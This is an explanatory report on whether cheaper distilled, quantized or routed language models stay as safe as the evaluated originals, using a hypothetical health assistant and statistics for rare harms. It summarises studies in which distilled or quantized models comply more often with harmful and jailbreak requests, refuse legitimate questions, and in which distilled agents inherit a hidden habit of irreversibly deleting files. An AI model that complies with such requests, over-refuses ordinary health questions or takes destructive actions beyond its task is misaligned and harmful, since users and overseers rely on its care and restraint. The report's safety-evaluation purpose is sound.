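# Judging the safety of a cheaper AI model that replaces an evaluated one, when serious harms are rare

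## What changes when a cheaper model takes over

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer normally tests its safety by having people and programs send it dangerous or delicate requests and count how often its answers go wrong. The results are direct evidence about the tested model and only indirect evidence about any other. Each token costs money to generate, and a cheaper model can often do most of the same work, so developers regularly replace the tested model with a cheaper one while keeping the same user interface.

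In this report, the *evaluated model* is the one that went through the safety tests, and the *replacement model* is the cheaper one that takes over its work. The two are easy to compare on everyday tasks, which produce plenty of failures to count. Severe harms that occur perhaps once in 100,000 conversations are much harder to compare, because a test of ordinary size will probably find none in either model.

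The savings can be very large. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Before the cut, Luna already cost 80% less than the flagship, Sol, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Sol's price did not change, so Luna now costs one twenty-fifth as much. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported the cut in the context of competition from cheaper Chinese models, and described customers as lately much more interested in price than in who has the best model.

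### How a model becomes cheaper

Distillation produces a new model. The developer has an existing model, the teacher, answer many prompts, then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student usually has far fewer parameters. In the fuller version of the method, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Training shrinks the gap between the student's probabilities *q* and the teacher's *p*, commonly measured at each step as the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. Training computes this sum only for the prompts in the training set, so how the student will behave on a prompt unlike any of them remains unknown. A model that uses all its parameters for every token needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a student one tenth the size of its teacher does about one tenth of the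 computing.

Quantization keeps the same network but stores its weights less precisely. Many models hold each weight as a 16-bit number. To reduce that to 4 bits, a program divides the weights in a small block by a common scale *s*, rounds each result to one of 16 whole numbers, and multiplies by *s* again when the model runs. Rounding changes a weight by at most half of *s*, unless the scaled weight falls outside the range of those 16 numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35, so it can sometimes run on one chip instead of two. It also generates text faster, because the chip has less data to fetch from memory. Whether these 70 billion tiny rounding errors together change a given answer depends on how close the model already was to giving a different one.

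Pruning deletes parts of the network. The developer runs the model on a sample of text, scores each weight or larger component by how much the output depends on it, and removes those with the lowest scores. Removing scattered single weights saves memory but speeds up the model only on hardware that can skip the resulting zeros. Removing whole layers leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any hardware. Developers then usually retrain the remaining network to repair the damage, often by distillation from the unpruned original, so pruning and distillation overlap in practice. The scores also depend on the sample, so a component that matters only for some rare kind of request will look dispensable if the sample contains no such request.

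A developer may instead offer a smaller model from the same family. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the most cost-efficient of the three. Models sold under the same family name have different weights and may also differ in training data and safety training. The smaller model may be a distilled or pruned version of the larger one, but a buyer cannot tell from the name and price alone.

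Savings that leave the model's weights unchanged give less reason to doubt earlier safety tests. In its engineering account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a 20% reduction in serving costs from rewriting the low-level programs that carry out the arithmetic, and a gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency from better speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at once, and the main model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. In the standard form of the method, the checking rule guarantees that the output follows the main model's probabilities, even though the small model proposes tokens.

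Routing keeps both models in service and uses a rule to decide which requests the cheaper one answers. The rule may depend on the stage of the work. In OpenAI's example of a programming job, Sol draws up the plan and Luna writes and tests the code. The rule may also depend on a quota. According to Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from the spring of that year, free users of ChatGPT got ten messages in five hours from GPT-5.3 Instant and then dropped to GPT-5.3 Mini. Under such a rule, a long exchange about a worsening symptom could begin with one model and end with another. Or a program may estimate how hard each question is and send the easy ones to the cheaper model.

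The arithmetic of routing is simple. If 70% of requests, all of similar length, go to a model at one twenty-fifth of the price, the bill falls to about a third (0.30 + 0.70/25 = 0.328). The rate of harm across the service is likewise a weighted average,

*h* = (1 − *r*) × *h*(evaluated) + *r* × *h*(replacement),

where *r* is the share of requests that the replacement handles. Each of the two rates has to refer to the requests that the model in question actually receives, and here a router can mislead its owner. The cheaper model may look very safe because it gets the easy questions. But a stroke described in five casual words also looks like an easy question, and a router that misjudges it will pass the dangerous case to the weaker model.

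### Which model answers a health question in ChatGPT

On 23 July 2026 OpenAI began offering American users a feature that connects ChatGPT to their medical records and Apple Health data. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Users on the Free plan got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called "our strongest model yet for health". OpenAI did not give cost as the reason for the difference, but it is a reasonable inference, because The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* had described GPT-5.5 Instant as matching the company's most expensive models on health tests "at a fraction of the cost".

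A month earlier, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, scored about as well as the company's frontier models on a combination of health evaluations, which use realistic conversations and rubrics written by physicians. In a comparison covering 3,500 responses, a panel of physicians rated its answers above those of older models and those written by other physicians, and found that it less often missed a warning sign or a needed referral. In live traffic, the share of health responses that automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell 71% over two months. The comparison with the frontier models rests on the company's own evaluations, as *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) notes.

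If all of this evidence is right, it is good evidence about the model's typical answers and fairly common mistakes, and the physicians' finding on missed warning signs concerns something close to the harms that matter most. But it can't establish how often the model does something disastrous. An average over thousands of answers hardly changes if disastrous answers go from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, and factual errors could easily become much less common while some much rarer failure becomes more common.

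Two weeks after the health launch, OpenAI made Luna the default model for Free users and for those on Go, the cheapest paid plan, and promised them unlimited text chats (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). On an internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, and 68% less common with Sol. Luna therefore produced such responses about 19% more often than Sol (0.38 against 0.32 of GPT-5.5 Instant's rate).

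The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained that free users no longer had any access to the frontier reasoning models. OpenAI objected that it was wrong to call the experience weaker, because the new default improved on the old one. Both descriptions are accurate, but they compare the new default with different models. Anyone who claims that a replacement is "as safe" therefore has to say first which model it is being compared with. The relevant comparison for a free user in August was GPT-5.5 Instant, while a company considering moving its service from Sol to Luna would need to compare Luna with Sol.

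The changes also come quickly. Free users had GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant in May and Luna in August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'* reported that in October they moved to GPT-6 Luna, while paying users got GPT-6 Sol. A six-month safety study of any of the first three models would have finished after free users had moved to another. The flagship models that users pay for are also retired. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that the 5.6 version of Sol will leave ChatGPT on 23 December. OpenAI explained that retiring old models "frees up compute" for newer ones.

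### A harm of one in 100,000

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a health-information assistant that holds 10 million conversations a month. The developer defines severe harm as advice that would probably cause death or lasting injury if the user followed it, such as telling someone with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. Under the evaluated model, this happens in an assumed 1 conversation in 100,000. That is the assistant's *harm rate*, the share of conversations in which a defined harm occurs under stated conditions of use. The conditions matter because the same model will have a different rate among people asking about vitamins than among people with chest pain.

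At that rate, ten million conversations a month produce 100 severe harms. Suppose the developer is considering a replacement that, unknown to them, would double the rate to 2 in 100,000, or 200 severe harms a month. To look for a difference, the developer runs 10,000 test conversations with each model, sampled to resemble real use. The expected number of severe harms is only 0.1 for the evaluated model and 0.2 for the replacement, so there is about a three in four chance that neither model produces any.

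The same test works well for a common fault. Suppose 2% of the evaluated model's answers contain some minor error, and the replacement doubles that rate too. The developer should then see about 200 faulty answers from the evaluated model and 400 from the replacement. Chance shifts each count a little, and a *confidence interval* expresses how much. It is a range around the measured rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. For 200 errors in 10,000 answers, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, and for 400 it runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%. These intervals are far enough apart for the developer to detect the increase.

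For the severe harm, a result of zero in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from zero to about 3 in 10,000. The test therefore can't rule out a rate thirty times the evaluated model's, which would mean 3,000 severe harms a month in deployment.

The developer might reject the replacement if even one severe harm occurs in its 10,000 conversations. This strict rule can raise a *false alarm*, a signal that the replacement is worse when it is not. A replacement exactly as safe as the evaluated model would still fail about 10% of the time by chance. The rule can also miss a real deterioration. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the replacement causes severe harms at twice the evaluated model's rate, the power here is about 18%, so the more dangerous model would pass more than four times in five. Larger tests do better, but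 harms this rare require far more than 10,000 conversations.

The developer is uncertain about the harm rate but can calculate the saving. If an average conversation takes 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the assistant costs $400,000 a month to run at Sol's price and $16,000 at Luna's. If switching to Luna doubled the harm rate, the developer would save $3,840 for each additional severe harm. Nothing published suggests that Luna would do this, and few people would knowingly accept such a trade. But keeping Sol would also harm people if its price meant limiting questions or offering no free service, since some people with chest pain would then get no advice when good advice would have sent them to hospital. Luna might also turn out to be safer than Sol. Even after a test of 10,000 conversations that found no severe harm, the developer does not know which of these situations it is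 in.

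## How distillation and compression alter safety behaviour

Before designing a test, the developer of the health assistant needs to list the ways the replacement might behave differently. Otherwise, the test will mostly measure whatever the available benchmarks cover. The list starts from how the replacement was made: which model its weights came from, what text the developer trained it on, which examples a filter removed, which languages the text contained, and how many bits each weight now has. Next to each of these, the developer writes the harm it could affect, the expected direction of the change, and the evidence for it. Suspicions without evidence stay on the list, because often nobody has looked for any evidence.

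A distilled model can match its teacher on overall scores and still do much worse on particular kinds of input, so overall scores are not enough to judge its safety. In *Lost in Distillation*, Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022) distilled models that detect toxic comments. The student trained on the most data did at least as well as its teacher on comments like those in the training data. On sentences written to probe particular weaknesses, it scored 0.664 against the teacher's 0.831, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the largest losses came on harmless sentences that contained a negated negative term.

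### Harms that need skill and harms that come from mistakes

A request for help with a dangerous project, such as making a poison, leads to harm only if the model agrees to help and the help is good enough to use. The harm rate is therefore a product,

*h* = *a* × *c* × *k*,

where *a* is the share of conversations that ask for such help, *c* is the share of those in which the model complies, and *k* is the share of compliant answers that would actually work. A weaker model should have a lower *k*. Its *c* may rise at the same time, because refusing depends on different training from being competent. If the replacement complies twice as often but its help works a third as often, this harm falls by a third. A test that counts refusals would show only the doubling.

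Models miss emergencies by making mistakes, so this kind of harm becomes more common when a model is less skilled. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 describes an emergency and the evaluated model misses 2% of them. That gives the rate of 1 in 100,000 assumed for the health assistant. If the replacement misses 4%, severe harms double. The same replacement can therefore be safer with poisoners and more dangerous for people having heart attacks. The developer should count the two kinds of harm separately, since an improvement in one can hide a deterioration in the other.

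### Learning to refuse from a teacher

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through examples and feedback during training. When a developer distils a health assistant from ordinary conversations, the training data may lack refusals, either because few users ask for anything dangerous or because a filter discards refusals as unhelpful. The student model then has no example of how to respond when someone asks what dose of a drug would be lethal. If the student already refused such requests before distillation, the new training may weaken that behaviour.

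Including refusals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on these answers with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Then they sent each student 3,150 harmful prompts from a different collection. GPT-4o was the *grader*, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as harmful. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. The table gives the students' rates.

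| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could have been due to chance. Gemma's unsafe rate also rose, to 19.8%, when the researchers trained all its weights instead of using LoRA. In larger models, the unsafe rate rose by 8.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama and 6.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, but only 0.9 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

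Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more elaborate answers were making the students less safe. A grading program classed about a third of the answers as "boundary" cases, which were safe but went into some detail on a sensitive subject or played along with a risky scenario before declining. After the team removed these from the training data, two students became safer than they had been before distillation. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the test contained only harmful prompts, so a student that had learned to refuse nearly everything would also have done well.

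None of this work directly tests the effect of training data without refusals. The closest support for that worry is earlier work, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which further training on entirely harmless data weakened models' safety. They also cite an anonymous submission, *To Distill or Not to Distill* (2025), which found more damage when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities than when they learned only from its answers, so giving the student more information from the teacher is not necessarily safer.

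In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers than smaller ones, but the larger teachers' students were not reliably safer than the smaller teachers' students. They used seven teachers that write out their reasoning before answering, and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had not been built to do so. Each teacher received a harmful or harmless prompt with the relevant safety rules, and wrote its reasoning and an answer. After a filter removed bad examples, the students learned to produce the reasoning and answer without seeing the rules.

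The students' failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. The unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before distillation, as measured by its token probabilities and internal activity, so some of its old behaviour evidently remained after distillation.

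Pathmanathan and Huang exploited this by generating eight answers and choosing the one whose internal activity least resembled the original student's. On three collections of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 28% to 35% less often on average. The reduction came from the selection, so it isn't evidence that distillation improves safety. If a replacement priced at one twenty-fifth of the evaluated model had to write every answer eight times, its output would cost about a third as much as the evaluated model's.

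### Languages that the training covered badly

An average over languages can hide most of a safety problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's unsafe rate rose by 1.7 percentage points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, which have plenty of training text. It rose by 6.1 points, from 8.0% to 14.1%, in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have much less. Gemma's unsafe rate rose sharply in both groups, by 14 points in the first and 18 in the second, while Llama's hardly changed in either.

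The distillation data contained no Swahili or Javanese, but two students still became more coherent in one of these languages after training. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were gibberish or irrelevant. Afterwards, its shares of coherent answers and unsafe answers rose by about the same amount. Llama also became more coherent in Javanese, but its additional coherent answers were safe. Qwen's case is a small example of a harm that had been limited by skill, because the model could not give dangerous help in Swahili while it could barely write the language. A developer who improves a replacement's languages should therefore check refusals again in those languages.

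All these prompts asked for something harmful, so the results do not show whether a distilled model would miss an emergency described in Bengali. It is reasonable to suspect that it would, because understanding the symptoms takes more knowledge of the language than recognizing a crude request for a weapon.

### Habits that pass through harmless-looking data

A student can learn traits from its teacher that the training text doesn't visibly contain, so checking that text can miss them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found this effect and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The text never mentioned cats, yet the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the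 GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It occurred mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, as is common when a company makes a cheaper version of its own product.

A fondness for cats is harmless, but Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, repeated the idea with a habit of deleting things. Their models were agents, which act by calling tools such as one that deletes a file or one that archives it. The main experiment went as follows:

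1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer.
2. This teacher wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never call for deletion, such as reading a file or writing a report.
3. A filter threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "erase" or "wipe".
4. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining plans.
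5. The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose either a destructive action or a reversible one.

The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, against 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase was unrelated to the teacher's habit. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because they too had learned from very short plans to act at once. In this first test, the agent only named an action. In a second test, its actions took effect and it could look around before acting. There, 33.9% of episodes with the deletion teacher's students ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions.

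In the experiment closest to a cheaper replacement, the 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter student. In the first test, students from three training runs made destructive choices in 28.0%, 21.8% and 0.0% of trials, compared with 3.6% for the original small model. The larger students also varied widely, from 8.8% to 59.8%. A safe result from one student is therefore weak evidence that another trained the same way will be safe.

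A second model checked all 1,200 plans for hints of deletion and found only one more to remove, yet the student model still picked up the habit. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted it. One possible cause is the initial filter, which discarded between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans. The selection of tasks that remained may have contained a pattern that was not visible in any single plan.

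The students' general test scores stayed close to the original model's, so they would have passed a check of ordinary ability. They also mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, making destructive choices in 0% to 3% of protected tasks in nearly every configuration. When the researchers trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, its students did not pick up the behaviour, although it may have been too weak in that teacher to pass on.

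The health assistant's cheaper model might similarly inherit a habit such as reassuring people too readily. The analogy is loose, because Dang and colleagues made their teacher dangerous on purpose, whereas the assistant's evaluated model has passed safety tests and presumably has milder faults. They also trained all their students with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, judging by its title, attributes subliminal learning to that method. If the claim is right and extends to agents, a developer who trains all the weights faces less risk. Until someone shows this, testing the student's behaviour in ambiguous cases is safer than relying on having cleaned its data.

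### Rare knowledge and missed emergencies

Quantization can damage what a model already knows, although it adds no new text from which the model could learn a bad habit. Knowledge of words that were rare in training may degrade first. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters at several levels of precision. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use each word in sentences.

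When quantized to the lowest precision, about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before, but they still used the words in fluent sentences. For example, one model correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song before quantization. Afterwards, its output labelled the word unrecognized but also included a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. All eight models in this size range lost more rare words than common ones, and the difference was significant for six of them.

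Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions even at this precision. The widely used 4-bit format Q4_K_M did no clear damage to any model with at least 1 billion parameters. Rarity does not always predict which knowledge is lost. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which compressed models of 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more accuracy on questions about well-known people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Forgotten vocabulary is a modest worry for a large health assistant at 4 bits, but a serious one if the developer puts a very small model on a phone.

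Perplexity, a standard quality check that measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, may not reveal the damage. It rose by similar amounts in two of the quantized models, 45% and 48%, but the first model lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

The study closest to the health assistant is *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026), which tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters quantized to 8 and 4 bits. Three of the models also answered realistic health conversations, including 19 emergencies. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's average score over all the conversations fell only from 0.236 to 0.229, but its score on the emergencies fell from 0.289 to 0.212. This pattern is especially worrying because a developer who checked only the average would miss the drop on emergencies.

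The evidence for this is thin, however. The test included only 19 emergencies, so the confidence interval for the original score ran from 0.09 to 0.49. Each model also graded its own answers, so quantization may have changed the grading as well as the advice. The other two models' emergency scores barely changed, even though one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 23% of its overall score. Twagirayezu and Mitra concluded that 8-bit quantization is safe in every case, but their own results include a 9% relative drop for Qwen on emergencies at 8 bits. With so few cases, chance could explain both that drop and the lack of one in the other models.

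### Rounding errors and refusals

Refusals can change after quantization too. Twagirayezu and Mitra sent their models 450 harmful medical requests, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of them at full precision but 30.7% at 4 bits. The same model's score on multiple-choice medical questions barely fell. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often after quantization, though the keyword-based grader may have caused that increase.

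Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why the direction of the effect varies by comparing three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on these prompts. In another test, Kaya began each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The tokens came from a copy of the same model altered so that it no longer refused. In this test, a grading program found harmful content in 18.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, while Llama's rate did not change. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

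Llama appeared to improve, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks. A frightened parent's question to a health assistant about an overdose could similarly resemble a harmful request, and refusing it could itself do harm.

To find the cause, Kaya treated the 4-bit copy as the original weights *W* plus a rounding error *E*, then built versions of the models with other errors. Shuffled or random errors of about the same size as *E* shifted behaviour in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Versions of the form *W* + *aE*, with *a* set to −1, ½, 1 and 2, shifted behaviour roughly in proportion to *a*, and the estimated effect changed sign at *a* = −1. The effect therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding errors and not only on their size. With half the real error, Llama's ability to predict text was almost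 unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in safety. One 4-bit method reproduced Qwen's change but not Llama's, and the Q4_K_M format produced neither change. The number of bits is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the change, so a developer has to test the exact copy that will serve users.

Evidence on whether 8-bit quantization affects safety is mixed. Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Q-resafe* (2025) reported higher safety risks at both 8 and 4 bits, though the increase was usually somewhat smaller at 8. When quantization included further training, the results depended heavily on the training data. With harmful examples in that data, attacks succeeded up to 83.7% of the time, while usefulness fell by less than 2%. Kaya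 and *Q-resafe* used different models and methods, so they may both be right. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), which checked its grading program against more than 21,000 human judgments, also found unsafe behaviour in quantized models, and trends at 4 bits differed among methods. Eight bits looks like the more cautious choice, but an 8-bit copy still needs to be tested.

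### The list for the health assistant

Suppose the developer distils the replacement from the evaluated model on ordinary health conversations and then stores it at 4 bits. There is fairly good evidence for some suspicions about how this affects safety, but almost none for others, including those that matter most here. Zhang and colleagues, Kaya, and Twagirayezu and Mitra all measured how often models went along with harmful requests (*c* in the formula above), but not whether the help would have worked, so *k* remains unknown. Their experiments therefore don't support the plausible expectation that a weaker model is less useful to a poisoner.

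None of these studies could measure a severe error that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary conversations. They used hundreds or a few thousand prompts, mostly chosen to provoke failures, and did not record injuries to users. Most of the models were also much smaller than a flagship model and its cheaper replacement are likely to be. The studies therefore can't show how much the assistant's safety behaviour will change, though it may change in similar ways.

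Missed emergencies deserve the most attention despite the weak evidence, because they fit the developer's definition of severe harm most closely. A developer who buys the replacement from another company should keep every row of the table, because they may not know how that company made the model.

| Suspected change | What it could look like | Likely effect on harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
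| The replacement misses more emergencies | It tells someone who describes a stroke in five casual words to rest | More harm | Weak: one of three models, 19 self-graded cases (Twagirayezu and Mitra) |
| It refuses fewer harmful requests | It answers a question about poisoning a relative | More harm after distillation; either direction after quantization | Fairly good for small models (Zhang and colleagues; Kaya) |
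| Its dangerous help is less competent | It answers the same question, but the method would fail | Less harm | None of these experiments measured it |
| It refuses more legitimate questions | It will not tell a parent whether the tablets a child swallowed are dangerous | More harm | Suggestive: one of three models, with harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks (Kaya) |
| It is less safe in languages with little training text | It refuses a request in English and grants it in Bengali | More harm | Two of three students, harmful requests only (Zhang and colleagues) |
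| It has lost rare medical knowledge | It writes fluently about a rare drug interaction and gets it wrong | More harm, mainly in very small models below 4 bits | Good for rare English words, untested for medicine (Singh and colleagues) |
| It has picked up a habit from the evaluated model | It reassures people in doubtful cases | More harm if the evaluated model has the habit | Good for deletion by agents, untested for health advice (Dang and colleagues) |
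| Its answers vary more between attempts | It sends one person with chest pain to hospital and tells another to wait | More harm | Indirect: distilled students answered harmful prompts inconsistently (Pathmanathan and Huang) |

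## Deciding how much of the earlier evaluation still counts

The developer of the health assistant now has safety results for the evaluated model and a list of suspicions about its replacement. Repeating every test would be slow and expensive, but reusing every result would mean ignoring those suspicions. Engineers who replace safety-critical software have long faced the same choice. For example, a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor must fail so rarely that testing alone can't feasibly prove it reliable. Engineers may therefore be tempted to argue that the old system had an excellent record and that the new one is at least as good.

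### What a good record is worth

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much this argument can support. They measured reliability as the probability that a system fails on a random demand, which for the assistant corresponds to the harm rate. Suppose the developer knows the evaluated model's rate, *p*, and has confidence *b* that the replacement's rate is no higher. A cautious assessor assumes the worst that fits these beliefs. If the developer is right, the replacement is exactly as harmful as the evaluated model. If the developer is wrong, it might cause harm in every conversation. The expected harm rate is therefore at most

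*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × 1.

With a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 90% confidence, this comes to just over one conversation in ten. That figure is implausible, but it follows from having no other information about the replacement.

Testing improves the bound quickly, because a model that harmed everyone would fail the first test. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, *n* test conversations without harm multiply the weight of each possible rate *x* by (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The bound is then the largest value that

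[*b* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *b*) × *x* × (1 − *x*)ⁿ] / [*b* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *x*)ⁿ]

takes for any *x* above *p*. The table applies this to the health assistant.

| Confidence that the replacement is no worse | Bound before testing (harms per 100,000) | Bound after 10,000 clean conversations (harms per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,001 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 10,001 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 3.8 |
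| 10% | 90,000 | 12 |

At 90% confidence, the worst case is a replacement that might cause about 11 harms in 100,000. It would pass all 10,000 tests about a third of the time, so passing doesn't rule it out. A much more dangerous model would probably fail the tests, and a safer one would raise the expected rate of harm less.

The bound of 1.4 in 100,000 looks surprisingly good, since 10,000 conversations can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate of 2 in 100,000. Most of the reassurance comes from the developer's stated confidence. Without it, the same clean result left a 95% upper limit of about 30 in 100,000. The two figures measure different things, because 1.4 bounds an average over the rates the developer considers possible, but a developer who merely asserts 90% confidence still gets a far better number without any more testing. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*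 (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to upper limits.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real use and that their outcomes are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) later dropped the independence assumption, but the tests must still resemble real use. Littlewood and colleagues considered replacing a system whose task and surroundings stay the same. But if a lower price attracts new users with different questions, the old harm rate may no longer apply.

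### When the old record is itself uncertain

The developer doesn't know that the evaluated model's harm rate is 1 in 100,000. Suppose the only evidence is 10,000 clean test conversations, from which the developer infers with 95% confidence that the rate is below 30 in 100,000. Doubt about the replacement adds to this doubt about the evaluated model. With 90% confidence in the replacement and another 10,000 clean conversations, the upper bound on the replacement's harm rate is about 31 in 100,000. Millions more clean conversations with the replacement would not bring that bound below 30 in 100,000.

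This floor exists because the assessor cautiously allows for the possibility that the old model is barely as good as claimed and the new model is no better. Littlewood and colleagues could get below the floor by assigning some probability to the old system having no faults. An engineer might defend that for a simple shutdown program, but it seems hard to defend for a large language model.

They also warned that one convenient shortcut is too optimistic, although it seems cautious. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might start from the existing beliefs about the old one and update them on the new system's tests. In one example, the old system was believed to fail about once in 1,000 demands on average, with some uncertainty. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000, whereas the cautious bound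 is 2.6 in 100,000. The shortcut assumes that a bad new system would be as bad as the old one might have been, which tests would soon reveal. But the new system could be better than the old one, fail rarely enough to pass the tests, and still fail often enough to cause trouble afterwards.

### A replacement that nobody thinks is better

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified their confidence that a new system was no worse than the old one, but they suggested some possible grounds for such confidence. A programmer who fixes a known fault usually improves the program, so 50% confidence would be cautious. Adding a safety check to an old system gives strong grounds for confidence about the failures that the check catches, although the check may introduce a design fault of its own. Formal analysis of the two programs may also favour the new one. In all these cases,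 someone changed the system to make it more reliable.

A developer who distils or quantizes a model is trying to make it cheaper, so there is no comparable reason to start at 50%, and for distillation the evidence is against doing so. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every student gave unsafe answers more often than its teacher, even when trained only on simple refusals. Kaya found changes in both directions after quantization, so a figure near 50% might be reasonable for refusals if the developer has tested nothing.

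The argument can still work with a weaker claim. Suppose the developer is 90% confident that the replacement causes harm at no more than twice the evaluated model's rate. People may be able to make this claim honestly about a cheaper model. The same formula applies with 2*p* in place of *p*, and after 10,000 clean conversations the bound is 2.4 in 100,000. Whether a doubling is acceptable is a separate question that depends on the margin, which is the largest worsening the developer is willing to allow.

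The developer should also set its confidence separately for each harm. It might be 95% confident that a much smaller model is no better than the evaluated one at designing poisons, but have very little confidence that it recognizes strokes as reliably. The developer shouldn't use the same clean tests both to justify its confidence and then to update it.

Even if the confidence is only a guess, an overseer can use the method to check whether a developer's claimed harm rate is too optimistic. The overseer can calculate how much confidence is needed to support the claimed rate, then ask the developer for evidence that justifies that confidence.

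### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

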